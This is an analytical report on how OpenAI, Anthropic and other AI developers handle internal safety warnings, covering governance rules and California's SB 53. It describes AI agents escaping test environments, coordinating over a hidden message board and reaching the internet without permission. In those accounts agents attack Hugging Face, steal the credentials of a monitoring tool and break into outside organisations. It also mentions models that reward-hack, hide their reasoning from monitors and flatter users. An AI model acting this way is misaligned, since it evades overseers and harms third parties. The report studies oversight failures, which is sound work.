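The first sign of the escape itself came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found that agents were reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI has not named the team or said whom the team told. It is also unclear whether the team could have stopped the training run. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to pass concerns upwards, which teams must respond and "who can stop a run or approve restarting it", which suggests the old rules were not entirely clear.

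On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents using the message board to move around the company's network, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI has not said why, how senior they were, or whether they knew what the other team had seen a month earlier. The weekend may have made it harder to consult anyone else.

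This is the easiest decision before the attack to fault, because the staff had a specific alert, knew that agents had caused it, and apparently had the authority to stop the work. Stopping one evaluation would also have caused little disruption. OpenAI later halted part of its training for two weeks, partly because of the attack. Even on the very generous assumption that a day without the evaluation would have set OpenAI back as much as a day of that halt, a one-day stop would have been worthwhile, counting only OpenAI's own interests, if it had more than a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) of preventing the attack. If the attack accounted for only half of the halt, the threshold would be 1 in 7. However, the on-call staff could not have known any of this, and people who watch agents all day see many odd things that come to nothing. OpenAI describes agents that cheat on their tasks as a familiar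 problem that it mostly fixes. An agent on the internet may have looked like one more example, much as the foam strike on Columbia looked "in-family", or within past experience.

On 4 July, the agents' activity caused part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to fail, and the company opened a security incident the next day. Its security team blocked the weakness it knew about and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

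Yet at least two groups of employees, the team in May and the responders in June, had seen the message board. The leaders, who could have stopped the evaluations, did not know about it and thought they were dealing with a faulty service. The agents were on the internet again within days of the repair, and on 11 July they got into Hugging Face's servers. Marshall's quality office had failed in a similar way with its records of O-ring damage.

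On 5 July, the leaders needed a shared log of strange behaviour by agents and someone assigned to read it before the tests restarted. Independent reporting lines would have helped them little.

OpenAI was late to learn that its own agents were behind the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked, as a worried customer, whether its own data was safe. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents on 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July. By then, the agents had also broken into OpenAI's internal systems and read the credentials of the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A monitoring tool that the agents can access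 lacks independence, as does a reviewer who reports to the head of the programme under review.

Nearly everything the public knows about these three occasions comes from OpenAI. Two non-profit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the attack and had access to the agents' records, but Forlini reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. All three missed signals came before that week. OpenAI wrote in its technical report of 26 August that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but admitted a mistake in its blog post of the same day by writing that they "should have".

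### The GPT-4o update and the Tumbler Ridge account

OpenAI had overruled doubts among its own staff before. In April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI withdrew it within days. By the company's own account, some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but it went ahead because the automated tests looked good and users who had tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

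The testers had mostly noticed a change in tone and style, and OpenAI had no launch test for flattery. Like Boisjoly on the night before Challenger's launch, they were experts who felt uneasy but had no figures to set against reassuring data. Launching despite a vague doubt was much less reckless here because a model, unlike a shuttle, can be withdrawn after launch, although a very agreeable chatbot can harm someone who is unwell within a few days. It is not publicly known who made the decision. OpenAI said that in future it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

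The other case concerned a user whose account OpenAI's automated review flagged in June 2025 because he or she had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal later reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do and that some urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police. The leaders banned the account but did not call the police, because they judged that the messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious harm. In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

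The employees who wanted to call the police look right in hindsight, but their leaders had a serious argument. Many people write about violence and never hurt anyone. Suppose reviewers debate 500 such accounts a year and one belongs to a future killer. If OpenAI reported all of them, the police would visit 499 people who posed no such danger, and users would know that their conversations could lead to a police visit. If long debates of this kind were rare, there were fewer false alarms for each real threat. The police also might not have prevented the shooting.

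OpenAI afterwards loosened its rules for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. The people who had argued for a report lost the argument under a threshold that the company's leaders later considered too high. If someone outside the team had reviewed a record of their objections every few months, OpenAI might have questioned the threshold sooner.

### When OpenAI stopped

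There is also evidence that OpenAI acts on bad news, even when that means losing the use of a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on a task for a long time. The company suspended access after the model failed in ways that tests before its internal release had not caught. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it learned of its agents' part in the attack, so it had stopped that model without a public disaster forcing it to.

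After the attack, OpenAI suspended much of the work in its research systems that could run code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on models it planned to release. This pause lasted two weeks, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI paused the training because of the attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI (2026) announced that the board's committee would oversee the review of the attack.

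Under the company's new rules, the people who respond to the most severe alerts are also expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, on-call staff had let the evaluation run because they saw no need to stop it, which would not have been enough under the new rules.

This rule will sometimes stop work over false alarms. Suppose the system raises 20 severe alerts a week, one in 50 is real, and responders can rule out 90% of the false ones in time. Work would then stop for about two false alarms a week (20 × 0.98 × 0.1) and for a real escape about once every two and a half weeks. That seems worthwhile if restarting takes an hour, but not if it takes three days. Researchers who lose days to false alarms will press for a looser rule.

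The new system had its first known test on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet through a fault in OpenAI's network. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days (IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*). In July, OpenAI had taken more than a week to learn that its agents had attacked another company. But the new safeguards had failed to keep the model off the internet, and when OpenAI reviewed its records, it found other cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had noticed.

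On 28 September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns after internal tests. This is the best evidence in the company's favour, because the executives heeded employees' warning about a finished product even though they would lose money by doing so. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has said that its training pause put it at a disadvantage against competitors, and that it had to decide without knowing whether they applied similar standards.

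But by then attorneys general had sent subpoenas and letters, newspapers were reporting each new incident, and another attack would have been a catastrophe for the company. Ignoring researchers had become much riskier than it was in the spring. The executives may have learned to take warnings more seriously, or they may have made the same kind of calculation as before, with more to lose by ignoring them. Under either explanation, they would behave the same way for now. If the second is right, they will heed warnings less as public attention fades, and Gehman expected cost and schedule pressure to return at NASA after about 18 months.

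Permanent rules are meant to prevent this. On the day it shelved the model, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, which are written arguments, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, though OpenAI called that an aspiration. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. According to IT之家, OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop research work within 35 seconds of an order, regardless of what the team running the work has set up.

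The reviews close much of the gap that the research model fell through, but they leave the reporting line largely unchanged. OpenAI says that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. The word "may" lets the people who want to move a model forward decide whether anyone else looks at it. OpenAI could, with little effort, require that any reviewer's objection go automatically to the committee. It could also name the people who can order a stop, and include someone who is not responsible for the research.

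### Three dismissals

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and on making models follow human intentions. Two of them had helped investigate the attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR, the researchers said OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information.

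Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him only orally, and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied having shared any of its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for getting into an executive's e-mail. She said she had once needed access for her work and could not get the IT department to remove it.

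OpenAI replied that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that their conduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote that the company did not fire people for raising concerns. The three had urged OpenAI's safety leaders in writing to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor models. The research leader "strongly" agreed with these recommendations. METR declined to comment, and the researchers did not answer NPR's interview requests.

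Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. A company that holds dangerous models and other firms' secrets has to enforce its rules on information, and researchers who investigate an attack handle more secrets than most. The rules for Korbak's job must have been hard to apply, since OpenAI had asked him to talk to METR. If he went too far, a written account of what he had shared would have shown it. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR is one of four outside groups that have since agreed to send embedded evaluators.

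Whoever is right, the remaining staff have to decide what to do the next time they see something alarming, knowing that three colleagues who worked on safety lost their jobs but not exactly why. The three warned of a chilling effect, and in November a report described fears among staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Even a truthful statement that nobody loses a job for raising concerns will not reassure employees who cannot tell which conversations with outsiders would break the rules.

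OpenAI could have reduced the damage by giving each person specific written reasons and having someone outside the management line, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, review them. Inspectors general lost their jobs in 2025 despite a similar rule, but the rule allowed a judge to find that the President had broken the law. The three researchers have no comparable rule to rely on.

### California's lawsuit

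On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept them under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack, broke its own internal policies, and had a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims.

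The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Times article described about a dozen incidents. The two figures may count different things, because an agent breaking a rule inside a test environment is less serious than one attacking another company. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give his office the details that would show how serious the 80 incidents were. He says it sent mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages in response to his subpoenas.

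OpenAI gave its fullest public answer to the central claims in August, before the suit. It accepted that monitoring did not cover these tests and that staff should have responded earlier, but presented the attack as unintended and hard to foresee. The company had tested the isolated environment, and the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. Bonta calls the attack entirely foreseeable. The two employees' e-mails support him on the lack of monitoring, and the agents' unauthorised internet access in May supports him on the risk of escape. The e-mails and the May incident are weaker evidence that anyone expected hundreds of agents to work together against another company.

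The two sides also differ on how OpenAI learned of its loss of control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it found out only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. In its August account, OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July started the investigation and that it then notified Hugging Face. Both versions may be partly true, because Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July had prompted OpenAI to contact the company.

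If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over its internal messages. The messages might show which executives answered the two employees, which people the team told in May, and why on-call staff let the evaluation continue in June.

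## Anthropic and other AI developers: written channels and how they have been used

The two OpenAI employees who e-mailed executives about monitoring depended on those executives to act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written more detailed rules than most competitors on where such a warning should go. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth above safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*.

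### The officer and the reporting channel

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework, puts a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer in charge of carrying it out. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks whether the work has enough resources, and receives reports that the company has broken its own rules. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a risk report on its models and collect criticism of it from colleagues. The chief executive and the officer then decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether the plans that depend on it can go ahead.

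The chief executive and the officer must both approve the report, so the officer may have stop authority. But the policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them and no rule about who can dismiss the officer. If the chief executive can, the veto depends on the officer's willingness to risk losing the job.

The first two officers, Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, were co-founders. Each of the seven co-founders owned more than 240 million shares in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. A co-founder doesn't need his salary and is much harder to sideline than an ordinary safety engineer. But he has about as much money at stake in the company's success as the chief executive whose plans he reviews.

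Staff who think Anthropic has broken the policy can report it anonymously or under their own names. They can choose between the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, one of the recipients must be a board member. Anthropic promises to investigate, document its findings and protect whoever made the report from retaliation. It updates the board every quarter on these reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and must promptly notify the board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

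Anthropic has used an outside platform for anonymous reports. The platform gives the sender a password so that investigators can ask her questions without learning who she is. This may partly solve the credibility problem that Guthrie and colleagues found with such reports, because an investigator who can ask for details has less reason to dismiss a report.

The board member who receives complaints about the officer can be part of management. In an earlier version of the channel, that board member was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. An employee who thought the officer was giving in to the chief executive would have had good reason to hesitate before writing to her.

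A more serious limit is that these promises cover only breaches of the policy. If an engineer believes that Anthropic is following every rule and still heading for a disaster, she can use the company's ordinary channels, but the policy doesn't require anyone to document her concern or tell the board about it.

Little is publicly known about how staff have used the channel. The best-documented breaches are those described in a review that Anthropic published in October 2024, after the policy's first year. According to Anthropic (2026), the company had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and in one area had not designed its tests to provide the safety margin the policy required. It judged that none of this had put the safety of its models at much risk.

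Anthropic then relaxed two of the rules it had broken. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin, which it said nobody yet knew how to measure. Its reasons for both changes are plausible, and it was right to publish the failures. But NASA's managers also had technical reasons each time they accepted a damaged O-ring. When a company changes its rules after breaking them, someone else therefore needs to check its reasons.

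### The trustees and the founders

That check could come from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive directly. Trustees who thought he was ignoring a warning would have to persuade the directors to act, or replace enough of them to form a board that would.

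After the chief executive and the officer approve each risk report, the trustees receive it along with staff criticism of it. This would have helped the deputy minister responsible for Phoenix, because the Phoenix executives left Gartner's findings out of their briefing. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the trustees the right to receive regular briefings, request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. However, the policy requires quarterly updates on suspected breaches for the board but not for the trustees.

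Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The trust kept its main power, which Anthropic had announced in 2023, to choose a majority of the board. The founders control a company that casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Outside investors therefore can't outvote the founders, and neither group can outvote the trust on the directors it chooses.

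The listing could still affect the trust through shareholder votes. In 2023, Anthropic said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If a similar rule still applies and the founders' votes count towards it, the founders could block any such change, but they would also need the support of few other shareholders to pass one.

As a listed company, Anthropic has a board committee for safety and risk. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Neither man works for Dario Amodei, so the committee is a natural place to send a serious warning. Daniela Amodei sits on the board's nominations and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq's rules normally require such a committee to be independent, but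 Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls the board.

### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes its own safety goals but says they are "not hard commitments".

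Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company stops and the others continue, it says, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will no longer be able to do safety research on the most capable models. In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay a model that could automate AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

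This reasoning may be right about competition, but the rewritten policy makes internal warnings harder to use. Under the old rule, an engineer could stop a model by showing that a required safeguard was missing, much as a missing weld record is enough to hold up a Navy submarine. Now she has to persuade two executives that the risks outweigh the benefits, which is a matter of judgement. The new policy also makes fewer firm commitments, so staff have less they can report as a breach.

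In exchange, Anthropic accepted a greater duty to account for its decisions. Its risk reports must state how much danger remains after its precautions and why the benefits justify it. If a decision depends heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, the board and the trustees must also approve the report. Requiring outside approval in this case is sensible, because executives who want to proceed can nearly always point to a competitor that would do the same.

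The new policy also gave staff more people to report to. In the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the anonymous channel led to the officer. Since February, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something would count as a breach, which should help those who are unsure and do not want to accuse anyone.

Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show the full, unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary security clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, because some of the information is too sensitive to share more widely. An executive who left out an important finding would still have to expect some of those employees to notice.

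Outside experts must review a report only if it covers models that could automate AI research and its redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. Otherwise, they review it only if Anthropic chooses to have it reviewed or the trustees request it. In a separate annual review, outsiders check only whether Anthropic followed its procedures, so a bad decision could pass if it was carefully documented.

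### Break-ins during tests

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI told the public about its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations. The break-ins happened during wrongly configured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic then halted external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident.

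Nobody has said publicly whether an employee warned about these tests beforehand, so the incidents are evidence of poor control over testing but not of a neglected warning. They also show that the channel leaves out a lot, because a badly configured test can let a model attack a stranger's computers without anyone at Anthropic approving a dangerous plan or knowingly breaking the policy. An engineer who noticed the mistake would have needed the authority to stop the test immediately, since a report that reached the board at the end of the quarter would have been far too late.

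The pauses show that Anthropic will stop some of its work once harm has occurred, and OpenAI did the same. Because both companies acted only after harm, the pauses are weak evidence of how either treats a warning when nothing has yet gone wrong.

### A resignation and a group chat

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly on 8 September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Irish Times, in an article from The New York Times, reported his colleagues' reactions in a group chat. One wrote that Coxon had said what they had all been saying. Another wrote that he had in effect "taken the group chat public" and that this was a good thing. So at least some of the staff shared Coxon's fears and had discussed them with each other before he left.

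It is less clear who else had heard them. Coxon is not reported to have filed a complaint through Anthropic's channel or raised a particular danger with the officer. He described his decision as mostly gradual and emotional, until "eventually it kind of snapped". He objected to the speed of the whole industry, which is not a breach of Anthropic's policy, so he may have thought there was nothing to report.

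A resignation like this is only weak evidence that the company ignores its staff, because someone can also leave after his managers have listened carefully and disagreed with him. Suppose a public resignation over safety has a 30% chance of happening in a given year at a company that ignores warnings and a 20% chance at one that answers them. The second figure is high because AI companies hire many people who are worried about AI. If both kinds of company seemed equally likely beforehand, one resignation would raise the probability that this company ignores warnings from 50% to 60% (0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2)).

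The later appeals are better evidence because they were addressed to people who could act. A dozen employees at several AI companies described the discussions to the newspaper, and six people said some staff were urging top executives to pause development until there were proper safeguards. On the Saturday after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He may have been responding to his staff, but the timing alone doesn't prove it, because the Hugging Face attack had already alarmed people inside and outside the companies.

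Some employees spoke publicly without resigning. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was more than a 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also voiced their fears. The New Voice of Ukraine described Hubinger as Anthropic's head of alignment science in late November, which suggests that he did not lose his job for saying this. An employee who accuses her managers of hiding a dangerous test result takes a different kind of risk, and the disputed dismissals at OpenAI may have reminded people of it.

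Staff have also begun to organise across companies. That week, the former OpenAI employee Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which wants to help workers hold companies to their safety commitments. It gives staff another way to raise concerns, outside any single employer's control. Such a group can make it safer to speak up and show executives how many people agree. But it has no right to see a company's test results, and members who share them could be dismissed.

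### The Axios report of 24 November

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI feared their companies' unreleased models could not be released safely. It cited more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the employees' worries were mainly technical. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat for its reward and get round restrictions, and the most advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them.

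The staff disagreed on a remedy. Some thought the problems could be fixed, others wanted to restrict future models to internal use, and others wanted to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, which supports stopping training more than restricting models to internal use. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases.

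Some employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. The news site IBTimes UK noted that Axios did not name these employees or give a response from executives to that charge. "People familiar with internal discussions" could include former staff, and the views of two dozen people can't establish what thousands of employees think.

If the report is accurate, though, researchers and executives at these companies argued openly about the dangers, disagreeing about how fast to go and whether people could stay in control, so managers filtering bad news was not the main problem. A more direct route to the chief executive would add little, because he has already written essays about the same risks. The staff would gain more from a decision-maker with less to lose from a delay, or from a rule requiring executives to answer their specific objections in writing. Anthropic could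 give those answers in its risk reports, but these cover models already in use, and some staff wanted to stop training the next ones.

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by then, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic is also moving more than 100 people, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security work.

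The article probably did not cause the delay. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* says that Anthropic had already told Axios it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to strengthen security, which may well be the same decision. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei said neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. If so, Anthropic stopped without waiting for a disaster, as its employees had been asking it to do since September.

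Amodei did not credit any employee's warning, and the company had other reasons to act. More than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day its shares began trading, and several well-known safety researchers had broken with it. Six weeks is far less than a halt to training, but Amodei considered it substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it is an example against the belief that investors punish any delay.

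### Scores for twelve safety frameworks

Anthropic's channel looks better next to those of its competitors. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria taken from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave their reasons for each company's score on each criterion, along with the passages they used. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

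The study's governance section covers challenge to management, audit and board oversight under separate headings. Companies get credit for challenge by having people who can question executives' decisions about risk, such as a senior risk officer. They get credit for audit by involving internal and external auditors, and for oversight by having a board committee or another body that supervises decisions about risk.

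Of the twelve companies, only Anthropic described a risk officer in any detail, which earned it 75% on that criterion. Three others scored 25%, and the remaining eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero for internal audit because their frameworks contained nothing about the audit team that Schuett recommends.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. If one company scores 100% for audit and zero for board oversight, and another does the reverse, each averages 50%, but a company that copied the best of both would score 100%. For governance, this combined score was 75%, compared with a median of 20%, the widest gap in any part of the study. Companies can't easily blame this gap on the novelty of AI, because AI companies have between them already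 promised most of these measures, and banks have had risk officers for decades.

The scores measure promises, and Stelling and colleagues warn that companies may not keep them. Staff may be afraid to use a channel that a framework describes well, and a company can have a poor framework but a chief scientist who listens to everyone. Ellul and Yerramilli compared banks' risk offices with the banks' later losses, but nobody has yet done this for AI developers.

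Some of the frameworks have also changed since they were scored. OpenAI added a governance framework in May 2026, and Anthropic rewrote its own framework. Anthropic's rewrite would probably raise its governance score a little, because of the trustees' new powers, and lower its score on criteria that call for a firm promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that companies that measure their risks against competitors' risks could lower standards together.

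### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework assigned review of dangerous capabilities to internal councils of senior staff, and Meta's left decisions about releasing models to the company's leaders. Neither framework described a separate channel for employees who thought the company was breaking it. Both companies have general hotlines that accept anonymous complaints. As listed companies, they must also let staff report accounting concerns anonymously under procedures set by the board's audit committee, but this requirement does not cover concerns about dangerous models.

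xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went further on paper. Its 2025 framework allowed employees to report breaches anonymously and promised to protect them from retaliation. But it did not name the person who would receive the reports or require anyone to tell the board.

An employee at any of the three could therefore raise a safety concern anonymously, but had no published assurance that anyone outside management would see it. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board are an advantage here, even though some of its directors are executives.

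A manager who passes on a safety assessment can change its conclusions, as reportedly happened before Google launched the chatbot Bard in March 2023. Bloomberg and The New York Times reported the following month that reviewers in Google's responsible innovation group had concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. Their director, Jen Gennai, overruled them. According to the Times' sources, she removed the recommendation against a launch from their document and played down the risks.

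Gennai disputed this. She said Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to recommend for or against launching it. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the list, and had then sent the analysis to senior leaders, who made the decision. Google said it had released Bard only as a limited experiment because of these internal debates.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a manager can add risks to a list and still remove its conclusion. She may also have been right about the reviewers' job. But a recommendation not to launch is the part of a review that busy leaders are most likely to read, and even a mistaken one would have shown them how worried the reviewers were. If Google had required her to send the original with her changes, the leaders could have judged whether she had corrected or softened it.

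## Laws and proposals that would give warnings at AI companies a route

When Google launched Bard in 2023, the company largely controlled whether its reviewers' recommendation reached the people making the decision. Legislators have since begun to regulate how AI companies handle warnings, and researchers have proposed auditors and outside assessors who would look for dangers themselves.

### What California requires

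The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which also have annual revenue above $500 million. Companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't be sure who has to comply. In January 2026, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, could identify only OpenAI as a large frontier developer, though the list has probably grown since.

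A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must cover risks from models the company uses only internally, and the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large developer that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for it.

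SB 53's whistleblower rules protect "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report a catastrophic danger, even if nobody has broken the law. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Other employees have to rely mainly on an older California law, which protects reports of legal violations, including violations of SB 53.

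Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report the status of its investigation and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. SB 53 requires this channel to accept reports of a catastrophic danger even when the company has followed every rule, whereas Anthropic's published channel covers only breaches of the company's own policy.

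### One warning under SB 53

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in San Francisco finds a flaw in the environment where the company tests agents that are good at hacking. An agent could reach the internet through the flaw, so she thinks the environment is unsafe. Her manager wants to finish the tests before fixing it because the launch is three weeks away.

Whether the law protects a worker depends first on their job. Someone who assesses dangerous models is a covered employee, but the position of someone who maintains the servers is less clear. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security, or only the few people responsible for catastrophic risks, and that a court may have to decide. Contractors probably have no protection, even though AI companies often hire them to test their models.

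Her warning must also concern a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. A leaking test environment is the right kind of danger, but she may not be able to show that it could cause that much harm.

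Suppose she puts the chance of an escape at 20%. Nearly all escapes would cost other companies about $20 million, but one in a thousand would cause just over $1 billion in damage. The average loss is then about $4 million from ordinary escapes (0.2 × $20 million) and about $200,000 from catastrophic ones (0.2 × 0.001 × $1 billion). The ordinary losses are twenty times larger, but they don't count towards the definition. She would have to argue that a 1 in 5,000 chance of catastrophe is a "material" risk, a term for which the law gives no figure. LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage people from reporting, and points out that New York protects warnings about significant harm to even one person.

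She can also report the flaw if it breaks the company's own framework. If the framework promises sealed test environments, the company is violating SB 53, and she can report this whatever her job and however small the likely damage. The same is true if the company has misled the public about its tests. But if the framework requires full safeguards only before a launch, as OpenAI's generally did in July 2026, there may be no violation to report. A company that promises less therefore reduces what its staff can safely report, although it must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

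If she is a covered employee and uses the anonymous channel, the company can meet its duty to update her by writing each month that it has looked into the matter and done nothing. The law doesn't expressly require it to give reasons, so this duty is weaker than a duty to answer. The officers and directors will see the response, but perhaps too late, since the launch is in three weeks and they might not hear of her report for three months. At OpenAI, only two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the break-in at Hugging Face.

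Anonymity may not protect her either. If only six people know the test environment well enough to have found the flaw, her manager can guess who wrote the report, and LawAI notes that the law doesn't stop a company from trying to find out. The law also doesn't specify who must run the channel, so it could be run by the company's lawyers or by an executive whom a report might accuse. She can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but SB 53 protects her from retaliation only if she had "reasonable cause" for the belief. If her case is weak, she could use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if she loses her job.

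She could go outside the company to the Attorney General, but SB 53 gives neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services the power to stop a test. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law, and the emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect her if she goes to a newspaper, even in an emergency.

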